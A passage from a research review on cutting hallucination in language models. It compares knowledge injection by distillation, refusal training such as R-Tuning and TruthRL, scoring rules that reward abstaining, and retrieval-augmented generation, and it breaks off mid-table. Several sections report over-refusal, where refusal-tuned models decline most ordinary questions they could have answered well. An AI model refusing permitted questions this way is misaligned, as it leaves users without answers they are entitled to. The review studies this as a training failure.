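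The student may therefore still learn a false fact that a developer has removed from the distillation questions. How often this happens in practice is unclear. The data were artificial, the student had the same architecture as the teacher, and the temperature was 20, far above the 1 or 2 in the distillation studies described earlier. The effect depended strongly on temperature, and very low temperatures eliminate it by turning soft labels into hard ones.

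### Training on text that has already gone wrong

The forward KL can correct a token only at positions that occur in the training text. If the student writes that text, an early mistake makes the rest less useful for training, as with the workshop wrongly placed in London. Cho and colleagues point out that this is a bigger problem for longer facts. If a student that must learn the code ABCD writes X first, the positions after X don't teach it that B comes after A or C after AB, so it has to learn the code from front to back. If the teacher writes the text, the student can learn every position at once.

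The team tested this with random codes for 64 keys. The teacher was the same model as the student but had the list of codes in its prompt. With the forward KL, training on correct text worked well at every length up to 128 characters. Training on the student's own text failed once the codes were longer than a few dozen tokens. This fits Tang and Yang's result, where the four-digit answers were short enough for either source of text to work.

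A teacher that lacks the answer may make its student less accurate. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 904 mathematics problems that it solved at most three quarters of the time. The teacher, Qwen3-4B, saw only the problem and the student's attempt. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, even as the KL divergence between student and teacher kept falling. They argue that a teacher shown a mistaken solution predicts how such a solution would continue, and the student learns to continue it too. Runs with the forward KL also lost accuracy. The same training pipeline raised a smaller model's accuracy from 43.6% to 48.2% on easier problems, so a software fault is unlikely.

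The evidence for this explanation is weak. The main test had only 30 problems, and the untrained student's score varied between 40.0% and 46.7% across runs. On the following year's version of the test, two of the trained students each solved one more problem than the untrained one. Training on correct reference solutions also lowered accuracy by 11.7 points in a single run, which mistaken beginnings can't explain.

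### Why on-policy self-distillation can still teach facts

The apparent conflict between Tang and Yang's title and SDFT's success with the disaster articles is mostly about the choice of loss, since SDFT worked best with the forward KL.

The teacher's context might also matter. In self-distillation the teacher has the fact in its prompt, while Tang and Yang's teachers had it in their weights. Cho and colleagues tested whether a document in the prompt is enough to make the reverse KL work. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 20 biomedical articles, one at a time, and asked closed-book questions. The model could list up to five answers and scored 1 if the first was right, ½ if the first right answer came second, and so on. The average score was 0.151 before training and 0.748 with the article in the prompt.

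| Who wrote the training text | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.324 | 0.450 |
| Teacher, with the article | 0.310 | 0.464 |

Forward KL did much better than reverse KL with either source of text, so giving the teacher the document does not remove the difference between them. Reverse KL still doubled the untrained model's score, so it can teach facts from a document. These scores count only correct answers and do not distinguish false answers from abstentions.

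Training length explains part of the remaining difference. The runs in the table made ten passes over the data. In the easiest test with random codes, the student learned all the codes within 100 steps with the forward KL, but was still improving after 400 with the reverse KL. Tang and Yang's students made three passes, at about a thirtieth of the learning rate used to train the teachers on the same tables. They might have learned more with a longer run or a higher rate.

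Results still conflict even with the forward KL. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested SDFT on recent news that three models did not know. SDFT reached 6 to 10% accuracy, compared with 36 to 48% for ordinary SFT. Their own method, which keeps the forward KL but trains on the reference answer instead of the student's own answer, reached 38 to 46%. Its accuracy fell when they replaced the forward KL with the reverse KL.

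The teacher in this test had the correct answer in its prompt but not the news article, whereas the SDFT teacher in the disaster experiment had both. This difference probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the teacher in the SSD experiments also had only the answer, and on-policy training with the forward KL worked well there. Training length is a more plausible explanation. Zhu and colleagues trained SDFT and SFT for the same number of passes over the data, but in the SSD experiments on-policy training had learned much more slowly than off-policy training. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

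Unlike the disaster experiment, the news experiment also reported truthfulness after training. The table shows scores on TruthfulQA, where models cannot abstain.

| Training on the news | Qwen2.5-3B: news, % correct | Qwen2.5-3B: TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B: news, % correct | Llama-3.1-8B: TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 58.6 | 0.3 | 54.5 |
| SFT | 36.8 | 36.8 | 48.3 | 38.5 |
| SDFT | 10.3 | 53.9 | 5.8 | 53.4 |
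| Forward KL on reference answers | 38.0 | 36.5 | 45.8 | 40.2 |

The two methods that taught the models much of the news also made them considerably worse at preferring true answers on other subjects, and soft labels did little to prevent this. Models trained with SDFT kept most of their original score, but they also learned few of the new facts.

Cho and colleagues propose using the forward KL only where the student lacks something. At each position, their method measures the forward KL, κ, and calculates a gate

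g = 1 − exp(−κ / τ)

The loss then weights forward KL by g and reverse KL by 1 − g, and the teacher supplies the next token of the training text with probability g. As the student learns, κ falls and the gate closes. On the biomedical questions, the best setting, τ = 0.3, scored 0.486, higher than any combination in the table above. With τ = 3, the method still scored 0.469, although the gate exceeded one half at fewer than 4% of tokens even before training.

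This targets missing facts efficiently, but the gate can't distinguish a missing fact from a mistake that the student has not yet learned. κ is 5.89 nats for the new fact in the first table of this section (with p = 0.001) and 0.95 nats for the rare mistake. With τ = 0.3, the gate would be almost fully open for both, at 1.00 and 0.96. With τ = 3, it would be 0.86 for the fact and 0.27 for the mistake. The difference is useful, but 0.27 is still well above the 5% share of forward KL that was enough to pass on the early ending in *ErrOPD*. Cho and colleagues did not test their method with a teacher that makes such mistakes.

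## Training a model to say it does not know

The methods described so far aim to give a model the right answer. Refusal training instead teaches the model to abstain when it would probably be wrong, without adding any facts. Unlike most injection studies, studies of refusal training usually report how often the model abstains.

### R-Tuning

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, find out what a model doesn't know by testing it on its own training questions:

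1. The pretrained model answers every training question once.
2. The software compares each answer with the reference answer. It marks the question as certain if they match and uncertain if they don't.
3. The software adds "I am sure" after the reference answer to each certain question and "I am unsure" after the reference answer to each uncertain one.
4. The model trains on the marked answers with ordinary SFT.

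A model trained this way still gives an answer, which may be false, before adding that it is unsure. A second version of the method trains the model to abstain by replacing the answers to uncertain questions with phrases such as "It is not known" and leaving the other answers unchanged. Gekhman and colleagues' refusal tuning works similarly, but uses SliCK to choose the uncertain questions.

The table shows results for the second version with LLaMA-13B, calculated from the answer rates and accuracies in the paper. ParaRel is a set of questions about simple facts, such as where a person was born. New topics are ones that did not appear in the training questions. The rows for ordinary SFT are based on the assumption that the model answered every question.

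| Test | Training | Correct, % | Wrong, % | Abstained, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar topics | Ordinary SFT | 66.5 | 33.5 | 0 |
| ParaRel, familiar topics | R-Tuning | 38.3 | 5.7 | 56.0 |
| ParaRel, new topics | Ordinary SFT | 41.8 | 58.2 | 0 |
| ParaRel, new topics | R-Tuning | 23.0 | 7.2 | 69.8 |
| MMLU, familiar topics | Ordinary SFT | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| MMLU, familiar topics | R-Tuning | 24.4 | 18.1 | 57.5 |
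| MMLU, new topics | Ordinary SFT | 51.2 | 48.8 | 0 |
| MMLU, new topics | R-Tuning | 32.5 | 15.8 | 51.7 |

R-Tuning removed at least two thirds of the wrong answers in every test, but also more than a third of the correct ones.

Many of these correct answers were probably lost because the labels describe the model before fine-tuning. On familiar ParaRel topics, the original model could answer only about 12% of the questions the R-Tuned model declined, while the model with ordinary SFT could answer at least 40% of them. (The SFT model got 66.5% of all questions right. Even if it was right on all of the 44% the R-Tuned model attempted, the other 22.5 points would have to come from the 56% the R-Tuned model declined.) Fine-tuning can make facts easier to recall, but R-Tuning labels them as unknown before that happens.

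Zhang and colleagues also marked questions as certain or uncertain without using reference answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers count as uncertain. This method ranked correct answers above wrong ones better than the original marking in 8 of 12 comparisons. However, the method marks a question as certain if the model repeats the same mistake every time.

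### When an answer is worth the risk

Whether abstaining is worth the lost answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On familiar ParaRel topics, the model with ordinary SFT and the R-Tuned model both score about 33 per 100 questions if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one. If a wrong answer loses three points, the model with ordinary SFT scores −34 and the R-Tuned model scores 21.

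Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state this cost in each question's instructions. The test sets a confidence threshold t and awards one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know". A wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. The paper mistakenly gives 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds. The table shows the value of answering at t = 0.75.

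| Chance of being right | Expected gain | Expected loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 × 3 = 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 × 3 = 1.20 | −0.60 |

Ordinary accuracy scoring has a threshold of zero, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday is worth making. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. They argue that adding specialised hallucination tests will not help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing, and that benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests programming, should state a threshold too.

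Stating the threshold also makes models easier to compare. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, its size determines whether a model that often declines to answer outscores one that rarely does. If it is stated, a single model can do best at every threshold by answering only when its chance of being right is above the threshold. Some school and university entrance exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used stated penalties for wrong answers.

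The argument depends on the model being able to estimate its chance of being right. At t = 0.75, an overconfident model that estimates 0.9 when the true figure is 0.6 will answer, and will lose 0.6 points on average.

### Rewards for abstaining

The same scoring can serve as a reward in training. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, because answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being correct is above 0.5.

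For each question, the model writes a group of responses and another language model grades them. The training algorithm, GRPO, then gives each response an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In a group of two wrong answers and two abstentions, the mean reward is −0.5, so each abstention has an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. If abstentions also earned −1, all four responses would have the same reward and the model would learn nothing from them.

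By Wei and colleagues' formula, a group discourages abstention only if its correct answers outnumber its wrong ones, although they describe one correct answer as enough. A single abstention has an advantage of 0.30 when grouped with one correct answer and two wrong ones, and −0.30 when grouped with two correct answers and one wrong one. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it gets wrong more often than right, as a threshold of 0.5 implies.

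The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it on other questions from that set. In the results below, the model received no documents. This version of R-Tuning counted a question as unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong.

| Training | Correct, % | Wrong, % | Abstained, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
| Ordinary SFT | 28.9 | 71.1 | 0 |
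| R-Tuning | 25.8 | 39.5 | 34.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, abstentions scored −1 | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0 |
| TruthRL, abstentions scored 0 | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |

TruthRL turned about 28 wrong answers per 100 questions into abstentions and lost fewer than two correct ones. R-Tuning lost 14 correct answers and removed only five wrong ones. The model in the fourth row has the best accuracy and would rank first on most leaderboards, but it gives more than three times as many false answers as TruthRL.

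TruthRL probably outperforms R-Tuning partly because its rewards depend on what the model can currently answer, not on labels from before training. When Wei and colleagues added fixed labels for unknown questions to TruthRL, its average score fell slightly. They also suggest that fixed labels can't reflect changes in what the model knows.

They also varied the reward for abstaining, in tests where the model had retrieved documents. GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so only the relative sizes of the gaps between the three rewards matter. Rewards of +1, +0.5 and −1 give the same advantages as +1, 0 and −3, which is the scoring for t = 0.75. The thresholds and correct answers below are calculated from the paper's figures.

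| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct, % | Wrong, % | Abstained, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

A higher threshold produced more abstentions and fewer wrong answers, as the theory predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 gives the best balance, but they measure this as correct answers minus wrong ones, the same score that training with a reward of 0 optimizes. If each wrong answer instead lost three points, the +0.5 reward would score highest, with 3 points per 100 questions compared with −2 for a reward of 0 and −23 for −0.5.

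### Checking the reasoning

A reward based only on the final answer can reinforce false reasoning that happens to reach a correct answer. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) therefore also checks the reasoning. GPT-4o-mini splits it into individual factual claims and compares each with passages from a knowledge base. The share of supported claims adds at most one point to the reward. The model also gets +2 for a correct final answer, +1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Leaving the reasoning points aside, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above two thirds.

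The table gives counts for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 300 SimpleQA questions, calculated from the reported percentages.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 234 | 61 |
| Ordinary SFT | 23 | 250 | 27 |
| KnowRL | 5 | 173 | 122 |

KnowRL reduced false answers by 61 and increased abstentions by the same number, whereas SFT increased both correct and false answers. After KnowRL, 173 of the 178 answers the model still gave were wrong. The model would have done better to abstain on nearly every question, so KnowRL produced only a small part of the increase in abstentions it needed.

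The reward for abstaining seems to matter more than the check on whether claims in the reasoning are supported. Rewarding correct formatting alone left 222 wrong answers. Adding the reasoning check raised this to 242, while adding the final-answer reward instead lowered it to 182. Using all three left 173. On a Chinese version of SimpleQA, adding the reasoning check increased wrong answers from 123 to 175.

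When Ren and colleagues scored abstentions at −1, the same as wrong answers, the model abstained more at first, then learned to guess. It ended with 236 wrong answers on SimpleQA. The incentive argument predicts this shift to guessing, because a guess might earn two points and never scores lower than an abstention.

### Injection and refusal on the same 100 questions

Wei and colleagues' Llama model started with about 40 correct answers, 45 wrong ones and 15 abstentions per 100 CRAG questions. If knowledge injection taught it the answers to 30 of the questions it got wrong, and it still abstained on the same 15, it would have 70 correct answers and 15 wrong ones. But Kang and colleagues found that training on answers alone can also teach a model to guess. If the Llama model guessed on those 15 questions instead of abstaining, and got them all wrong, it would have 30 wrong answers.

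The table compares these two invented outcomes with TruthRL's actual result. The last two columns subtract one or three points for each wrong answer.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 45 | 15 | −5 | −95 |
| Injection, abstentions kept | 70 | 15 | 15 | 55 | 25 |
| Injection, abstentions lost | 70 | 30 | 0 | 40 | −20 |
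| Refusal training (TruthRL) | 39 | 16 | 45 | 23 | −9 |

At a penalty of 3, knowledge injection beats refusal training only if the model still declines to answer some questions. A model with injected knowledge that answers every question would have to get 84 right to give as few false answers as TruthRL.

Knowledge injection is more useful to someone who needs the answers, but it works only for facts in the training text. Refusal training can reduce false answers about facts the developer never collected, as TruthRL did on test questions that were not in its training set. A developer could use both, and it would then make sense to test what the model knows after injection, because labels made before injection would teach the model to decline questions about facts it has just learned.

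### Examples that the model lacks the knowledge for

Most fine-tuning data consists of general instructions rather than short questions, and some of the responses contain facts that the model doesn't have. Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Verification to Nip Hallucination in the Bud*, tested several ways of dealing with such examples. Their method, Knowledge Consistent Alignment, first finds the examples:

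1. GPT-3.5 decides whether an instruction requires outside knowledge and, if so, writes a short reference text containing it.
2. GPT-3.5 writes three multiple-choice questions about that text.
3. The model answers them without seeing the text. Unless it gets all three right, the example counts as one it lacks the knowledge for.

The team then fine-tuned models on 70,000 instructions with one of four treatments. Standard tuning leaves these examples unchanged, open-book tuning adds the reference text to the instruction, discard tuning removes the example, and refusal tuning replaces the response with a statement that the model doesn't know the facts it needs.

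GPT-4 judged whether each response contained a statement that conflicted with the reference text or known facts, and rated the response's helpfulness from 1 to 10. Wan and colleagues leave refusals out of their hallucination rates. The table adds them back for Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA, where the model wrote its own answers, on the assumption that it refused nothing under the other three treatments.

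| Treatment | No false statement, % | False statement, % | Refused, % | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36 | 64 | 0 | 6.93 |
| Open-book | 41 | 59 | 0 | 6.87 |
| Discard | 46 | 54 | 0 | 6.92 |
| Refusal | 32 | 31 | 36 | 4.95 |

Refusal tuning halved the share of responses with false statements, but it also slightly reduced the share of responses without false statements. Discarding the examples had a smaller effect on false statements but did not make the model less helpful.

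This was the largest improvement from discarding in the study. Across four models and four tests, discarding lowered the hallucination rate in all 16 comparisons, but the median reduction was only about two percentage points. A difference that small could easily be due to chance in a single test of 80 to 300 prompts. The fact that the rate fell in every comparison is better evidence that unfamiliar facts in fine-tuning data contribute to hallucination, although most false statements remained when those facts were discarded.

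Open-book tuning helped Llama 2 and Mistral models slightly, but it raised Pythia 7B's hallucination rate on one test from 58% to 66%. Wan and colleagues suggest that Pythia came to depend on having a reference text, which about 30% of its training examples needed.

### Refusing too much

After refusal tuning, Pythia refused 95% of the TruthfulQA questions and 62% of the prompts in a general instruction test. Its helpfulness score on TruthfulQA fell from 4.49 to 1.13. Its reported hallucination rate on TruthfulQA also fell, from 85% to 60%, but the 60% covers only the few questions it still answered.

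Refusals don't always follow from a lack of knowledge. Llama 2 13B had fewer unfamiliar training examples than the 7B model, yet it refused more often on three of the four tests. On the general instruction test, it refused 30% of prompts, while the 7B model refused 18%. The refusals weren't random, because the models with standard tuning hallucinated considerably more on prompts that their refusal-tuned versions declined. But even when the risk of error is high, a model can refuse a prompt that it would have answered well.

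A model may refuse unanswerable questions because it refuses most questions. Zhang and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B on questions with false premises, such as why mice can catch cats. After training with the version of R-Tuning that abstains, the model refused 98% of them, compared with 18% after standard supervised fine-tuning. But the same R-Tuned model also declined about 90% of ordinary MMLU questions, so much of its caution had little to do with the false premises.

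Models can also fail on types of questions their refusal training didn't cover. Wei and colleagues tested their CRAG-trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training on factual questions | Correct, % | Wrong, % | Abstained, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 16.3 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary SFT | 16.3 | 83.7 | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 2.4 | 6.4 | 91.3 |
| SFT on the model's own reasoning, with some abstentions | 79.5 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
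| TruthRL | 84.6 | 12.7 | 2.7 |

R-Tuning made the model decline problems it could previously solve. The refusal labels may not be the main cause, since ordinary SFT, which doesn't use them, reduced accuracy almost as much. Both methods train on short answers, which probably stopped the model from working through each problem. SFT on the model's own reasoning reduced accuracy much less, even though some of its examples ended in "I don't know". Abstaining after R-Tuning may therefore have been reasonable, because fine-tuning had damaged the model's ability to solve the problems.

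R-Tuning can also make a model abstain too rarely. On CRAG questions about which of two things is larger or came first, a model trained with R-Tuning abstained 6% of the time and answered incorrectly 44% of the time. A model trained with TruthRL answered 17% of these questions incorrectly.

TruthRL depends heavily on its grader. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based check, the trained model abstained on 96% of CRAG questions and got almost none right. A rule that rejects correct answers because of their wording lowers the expected reward for answering, so the model learns to abstain. TruthRL also made Qwen2.5-7B too cautious on some difficult questions. On MuSiQue, where each answer requires several facts, the model's wrong answers fell from 77% to 5%, but its correct answers also fell from 8% to 4%.

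### Current models

The strongest models' net scores on AA-Omniscience (correct answers minus wrong ones) have risen quickly. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra first with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 67. The wrong answers and abstentions below are calculated from accuracies and net scores.

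| Model | Correct, % | Wrong, % | Abstained or partly correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67 | 24 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 79 | 12 | 9 |

The newer model gives half as many false answers, entirely because it answers more questions correctly. Abstentions and partly correct answers stayed at about 9%. The comparison probably understates the gain, because an October revision of the test removed questions that had become too easy.

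Other developers' models are far more cautious. Artificial Analysis lists a 4% hallucination rate for both Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, which means each gives at most 4 wrong answers per 100 questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest rate, at 8%. Small models lack most obscure facts, so it probably gets this rate by declining to answer most of the test.

Which model is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If three points were deducted for each wrong answer, Fable 5.2 would score about 43. A model with a hallucination rate of 4% could match that score with only 49 correct answers per 100 questions, because it would give two wrong answers.

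## Giving the model documents when it answers

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds facts through the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model can still answer falsely if the search misses the right document or if the model misuses the documents it receives. Knowledge injection also adds facts but can cause new errors, while refusal training reduces false answers without adding any facts.

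### From a question to a passage

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. It would work as follows for Tarnby Kettles, the invented company that moved its repair workshop from Leeds to Hull.

1. The software cuts the company's documents into chunks of a few hundred tokens.
2. An embedding model, a small network that turns text into a vector, computes a vector for each chunk. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
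3. A user asks "Where does Tarnby Kettles repair its products?" and the embedding model computes a vector for the question.
4. The software takes the dot product of the question's vector with each chunk's vector and picks the K chunks with the highest results.
5. It places those chunks before the question in the prompt, and the language model writes an answer.

The search may rank the memo about the move below five chunks about kettle prices. Even if the search finds the memo, the model may ignore it and answer "Leeds" from its weights. A chunk may also end after "moved its repair workshop from Leeds", leaving the model with half of the fact, and it may make up the rest.

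Retrieving more chunks makes it more likely that the right one is in the prompt, but also adds irrelevant text. Ovadia and colleagues tried one to five chunks and found no number that worked best across models and subjects.

### Early evidence

In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) tested retrieval on BART-Large, a model with 400 million weights. They trained it on conversations in which one person could consult Wikipedia, then tested it on new topics. Annotators read 100 responses from each version and marked whether each response contained anything false and whether it contained anything correct and informative. A response could meet both criteria.

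| Version | Passages | Some false content, % | Some correct knowledge, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0 | 68.2 | 34.1 |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6 | 94.9 |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0 | 93.2 |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5 | 88.7 |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9 | 96.1 |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8 | 81.4 |

RAG-Sequence uses one passage for a whole response, RAG-Token can use a different passage for each token, and FiD-RAG reads all the passages together. The annotators worked in the same lab and saw a retrieved passage beside each response, so they could tell which versions used retrieval, but this is unlikely to explain a drop from 68% to below 10%. With FiD-RAG, using 25 passages instead of five more than doubled the share of responses with false content, which suggests that extra passages can make responses less accurate.

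Without retrieval, BART wrote that the footballer Thierry Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. FiD-RAG gave the correct year, 1977, but called him the current manager of Monaco. He had left that job after the date of the researchers' copy of Wikipedia, so the response was faithful to its source but factually wrong.

Facts in the prompt can also come from a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the links between them. Martino, Iannelli and Truong (2023), in *Knowledge Injection to Counter Large Language Model (LLM) Hallucination*, used one to reply to customer reviews of shops. Their software followed links from the review to the shop and its brand, and copied details such as the phone number into the prompt. They call this knowledge injection, although the facts go into the prompt, not the weights. Both versions of their model, a BLOOM with 560 million weights,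 had trained on about 35,000 reviews and human replies.

With the added facts, the average number of true statements per reply rose from 0.61 to 1.86, while the number of false ones fell only from 0.23 to 0.19. The drop in false statements could easily be due to chance, since there were about 15 in 64 replies without the facts and 15 in 78 replies with them. The share of statements that were false fell from 27% to 9%, mainly because the replies contained more true ones.

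### When the passages do not contain the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines whether RAG's errors come from the search or from the model. It sorts questions by whether the retrieved text is sufficient, meaning that it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for a question about Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. The answer it supports doesn't have to be true, so software can check for sufficiency without an answer key. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels about sufficiency on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

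Five models from 2024 answered the same 115 questions. Human labelers judged the text sufficient for 63 of the questions and insufficient for the other 52. The table gives percentages of each group.

| Model | Sufficient: correct / wrong / abstained | Insufficient: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84 / 14 / 2 | 10 / 40 / 50 |
| GPT-4o | 83 / 13 / 5 | 23 / 15 / 62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 / 3 / 11 | 10 / 37 / 54 |
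| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78 / 17 / 5 | 8 / 19 / 73 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71 / 25 / 3 | 10 / 35 / 56 |

Claude gave two wrong answers when the text was sufficient and 19 when it was not, so a better search could have prevented most of its errors. GPT-4o gave eight in each case, so even a perfect search would have left about half of its errors.

Retrieved text can also make a model abstain less often. On MuSiQue's multi-fact questions, Mistral 7B got 6.6% of questions right and 63.6% wrong without documents, and abstained on 29.8%. With documents, it got 28.8% right and 59.4% wrong, and abstained on 11.8%. Correct answers rose by 22 points, while abstentions fell by 18 and wrong answers by only four. On HotpotQA, retrieval reduced the same model's wrong answers much more, from 60.4% to 44.2%.

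Joren and colleagues report that abstention also fell sharply for stronger models, from 84.1% to 52% for Claude and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The 52% and 18.6% figures probably cover only questions for which the text was insufficient, because Claude correctly answered more than half of the questions in each full test set.

Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would remove correct answers as well as wrong ones. On the larger test sets, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude correctly answered between a third and three fifths of the questions with insufficient text. Some of these answers came from the models' parametric knowledge, and some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the text supplied one missing fact and parametric knowledge supplied the rest.

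The team therefore trained a simple classifier to predict errors from whether the text was sufficient and how confident the model was. The system abstains when the predicted risk of error is too high. This raised the share of its answers that were correct by up to 10 points compared with using confidence alone, but it did not help Gemma on MuSiQue.

Fine-tuning the model to abstain worked much less well. The researchers trained Mistral on 2,000 MuSiQue examples and changed the answer to "I don't know" in 400 that had insufficient text. Its abstentions then fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its wrong answers rose to 74.8%. Training on the original answers alone had removed all abstentions, so the new labels restored only a few of them. The labels also fit the model's abilities poorly, because it could have answered some of those 400 questions despite the insufficient text.

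Many current models can search the web themselves. *HalluHard* (2026) tests GPT and Claude models with and without search in three-turn conversations. It tests Gemini only without search because the grader could not open the links that Gemini's search returned. On programming questions, the grader marks a whole response as a hallucination if it contains even one invented installation step, import or function call, so a response with five invented function calls would still count as a hallucination if search removed four of them. Rates on this test are therefore not comparable with the shares of wrong answers in the table above.

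### Retrieval against injection

Early comparisons favoured retrieval. Ovadia and colleagues tested three small models on 910 four-option questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. They injected knowledge by continuing to pretrain the models on Wikipedia articles, with or without ten paraphrases of each chunk. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

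| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| Injection, original text | 50.4 | 21.9 | 51.1 |
| Injection, with paraphrases | 58.8 | 39.2 | 56.6 |
| RAG | 87.5 | 58.5 | 87.6 |
| RAG and injection with paraphrases | 83.0 | 52.0 | 82.6 |

RAG easily beat knowledge injection, but the test favored RAG because GPT-4 wrote each question from a single chunk and the search looked through the same chunks. Injection also used far less text than later methods such as EntiGraph, and its accuracy rose with every added paraphrase.

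Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found a different ranking in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*. Their questions covered events from 2024 and required the model to combine several facts, so a search had to find more than one piece of evidence. Mistral 7B scored 27.6% before training, 32.0% after continued pretraining, 65.4% with RAG and 81.3% after SFT. The order was the same for two Llama models.

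SFT had a large advantage in this test. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the fine-tuned model's training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions, but both worked from the same passages, so the model had practised on questions about much the same facts in the same four-option format. The RAG model had only three worked examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned model may also have learned what correct options tend to look like, which the paper acknowledges as a general problem with this kind of training. The study did not test a fine-tuned model that also received retrieved passages, which would have been a fairer comparison.

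*RING* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger collection of about 170,000 Chinese news articles from June and July 2025 and their English translations. GPT-5 wrote 10,000 test questions. The RING method adds a copy of the model's feed-forward layers and trains the copy on the articles, while the original layers remain available for other text. The model then learns to write out a relevant passage from memory before it answers. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for recalling the right passage and for answering correctly.

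The table shows accuracy on the English questions and the time in seconds to the first output token. In the last row, a second model rereads the ten chunks that the search ranked highest and keeps the best three.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, % correct | Seconds | Qwen3-14B, % correct | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 0.30 | 7.3 | 0.57 |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.9 | 0.39 | 28.8 | 0.60 |
| RING | 35.1 | 0.40 | 41.2 | 0.78 |
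| RAG, one chunk | 33.8 | 1.81 | 31.8 | 2.60 |
| RAG, five chunks | 37.2 | 4.05 | 35.2 | 4.85 |
| RAG, best three of ten | 39.5 | 4.05 | 38.3 | 4.85 |

The best RAG system beat RING with the smaller model and lost to it with the larger one. On Chinese questions, RAG won at both sizes, by 41.1% to 32.4% and 39.8% to 37.9%. Every RAG system did worse on the English questions with the larger model, although a larger model should be at least as good at reading the same text. This drop accounts for part of RING's lead with the larger model.

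RING's speed advantage is also smaller than it appears in the table. Its first token starts the recalled passage, which is usually about 200 tokens long, so the user waits longer for the answer itself.

None of these three studies separates false answers from abstentions. The first two forced the model to choose an option. In the news test, the best system answered about 41% of the questions correctly. That test's main comparison has no run with the right article always in the prompt, so it is unclear how many of RAG's failures came from the search and how many from the model.

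### Using both

A search can fail on one question and a model's memory on another, so a system that uses both can cover some of the failures of each. If the search finds the right passage for a share s of the questions, then

accuracy = s × accuracy when found + (1 − s) × accuracy when missed

Knowledge injection can raise the last term because the model can fall back on what it learned in training. Bhushan and colleagues measured this with DKL, their method of training the base model and merging the result into the instruction-following one. They tested Mistral 7B on 313 questions about the roughly 15,000-word IBM storage manual, with five retrieved passages in the prompt. PA-RAG is an earlier method that fine-tunes the instruction-following model on synthetic question-answer pairs.

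| Model | Passage found, % correct | Passage missed, % correct | All questions, % correct | No passages in prompt, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.3 | 54.2 | 71.8 | 53.7 |
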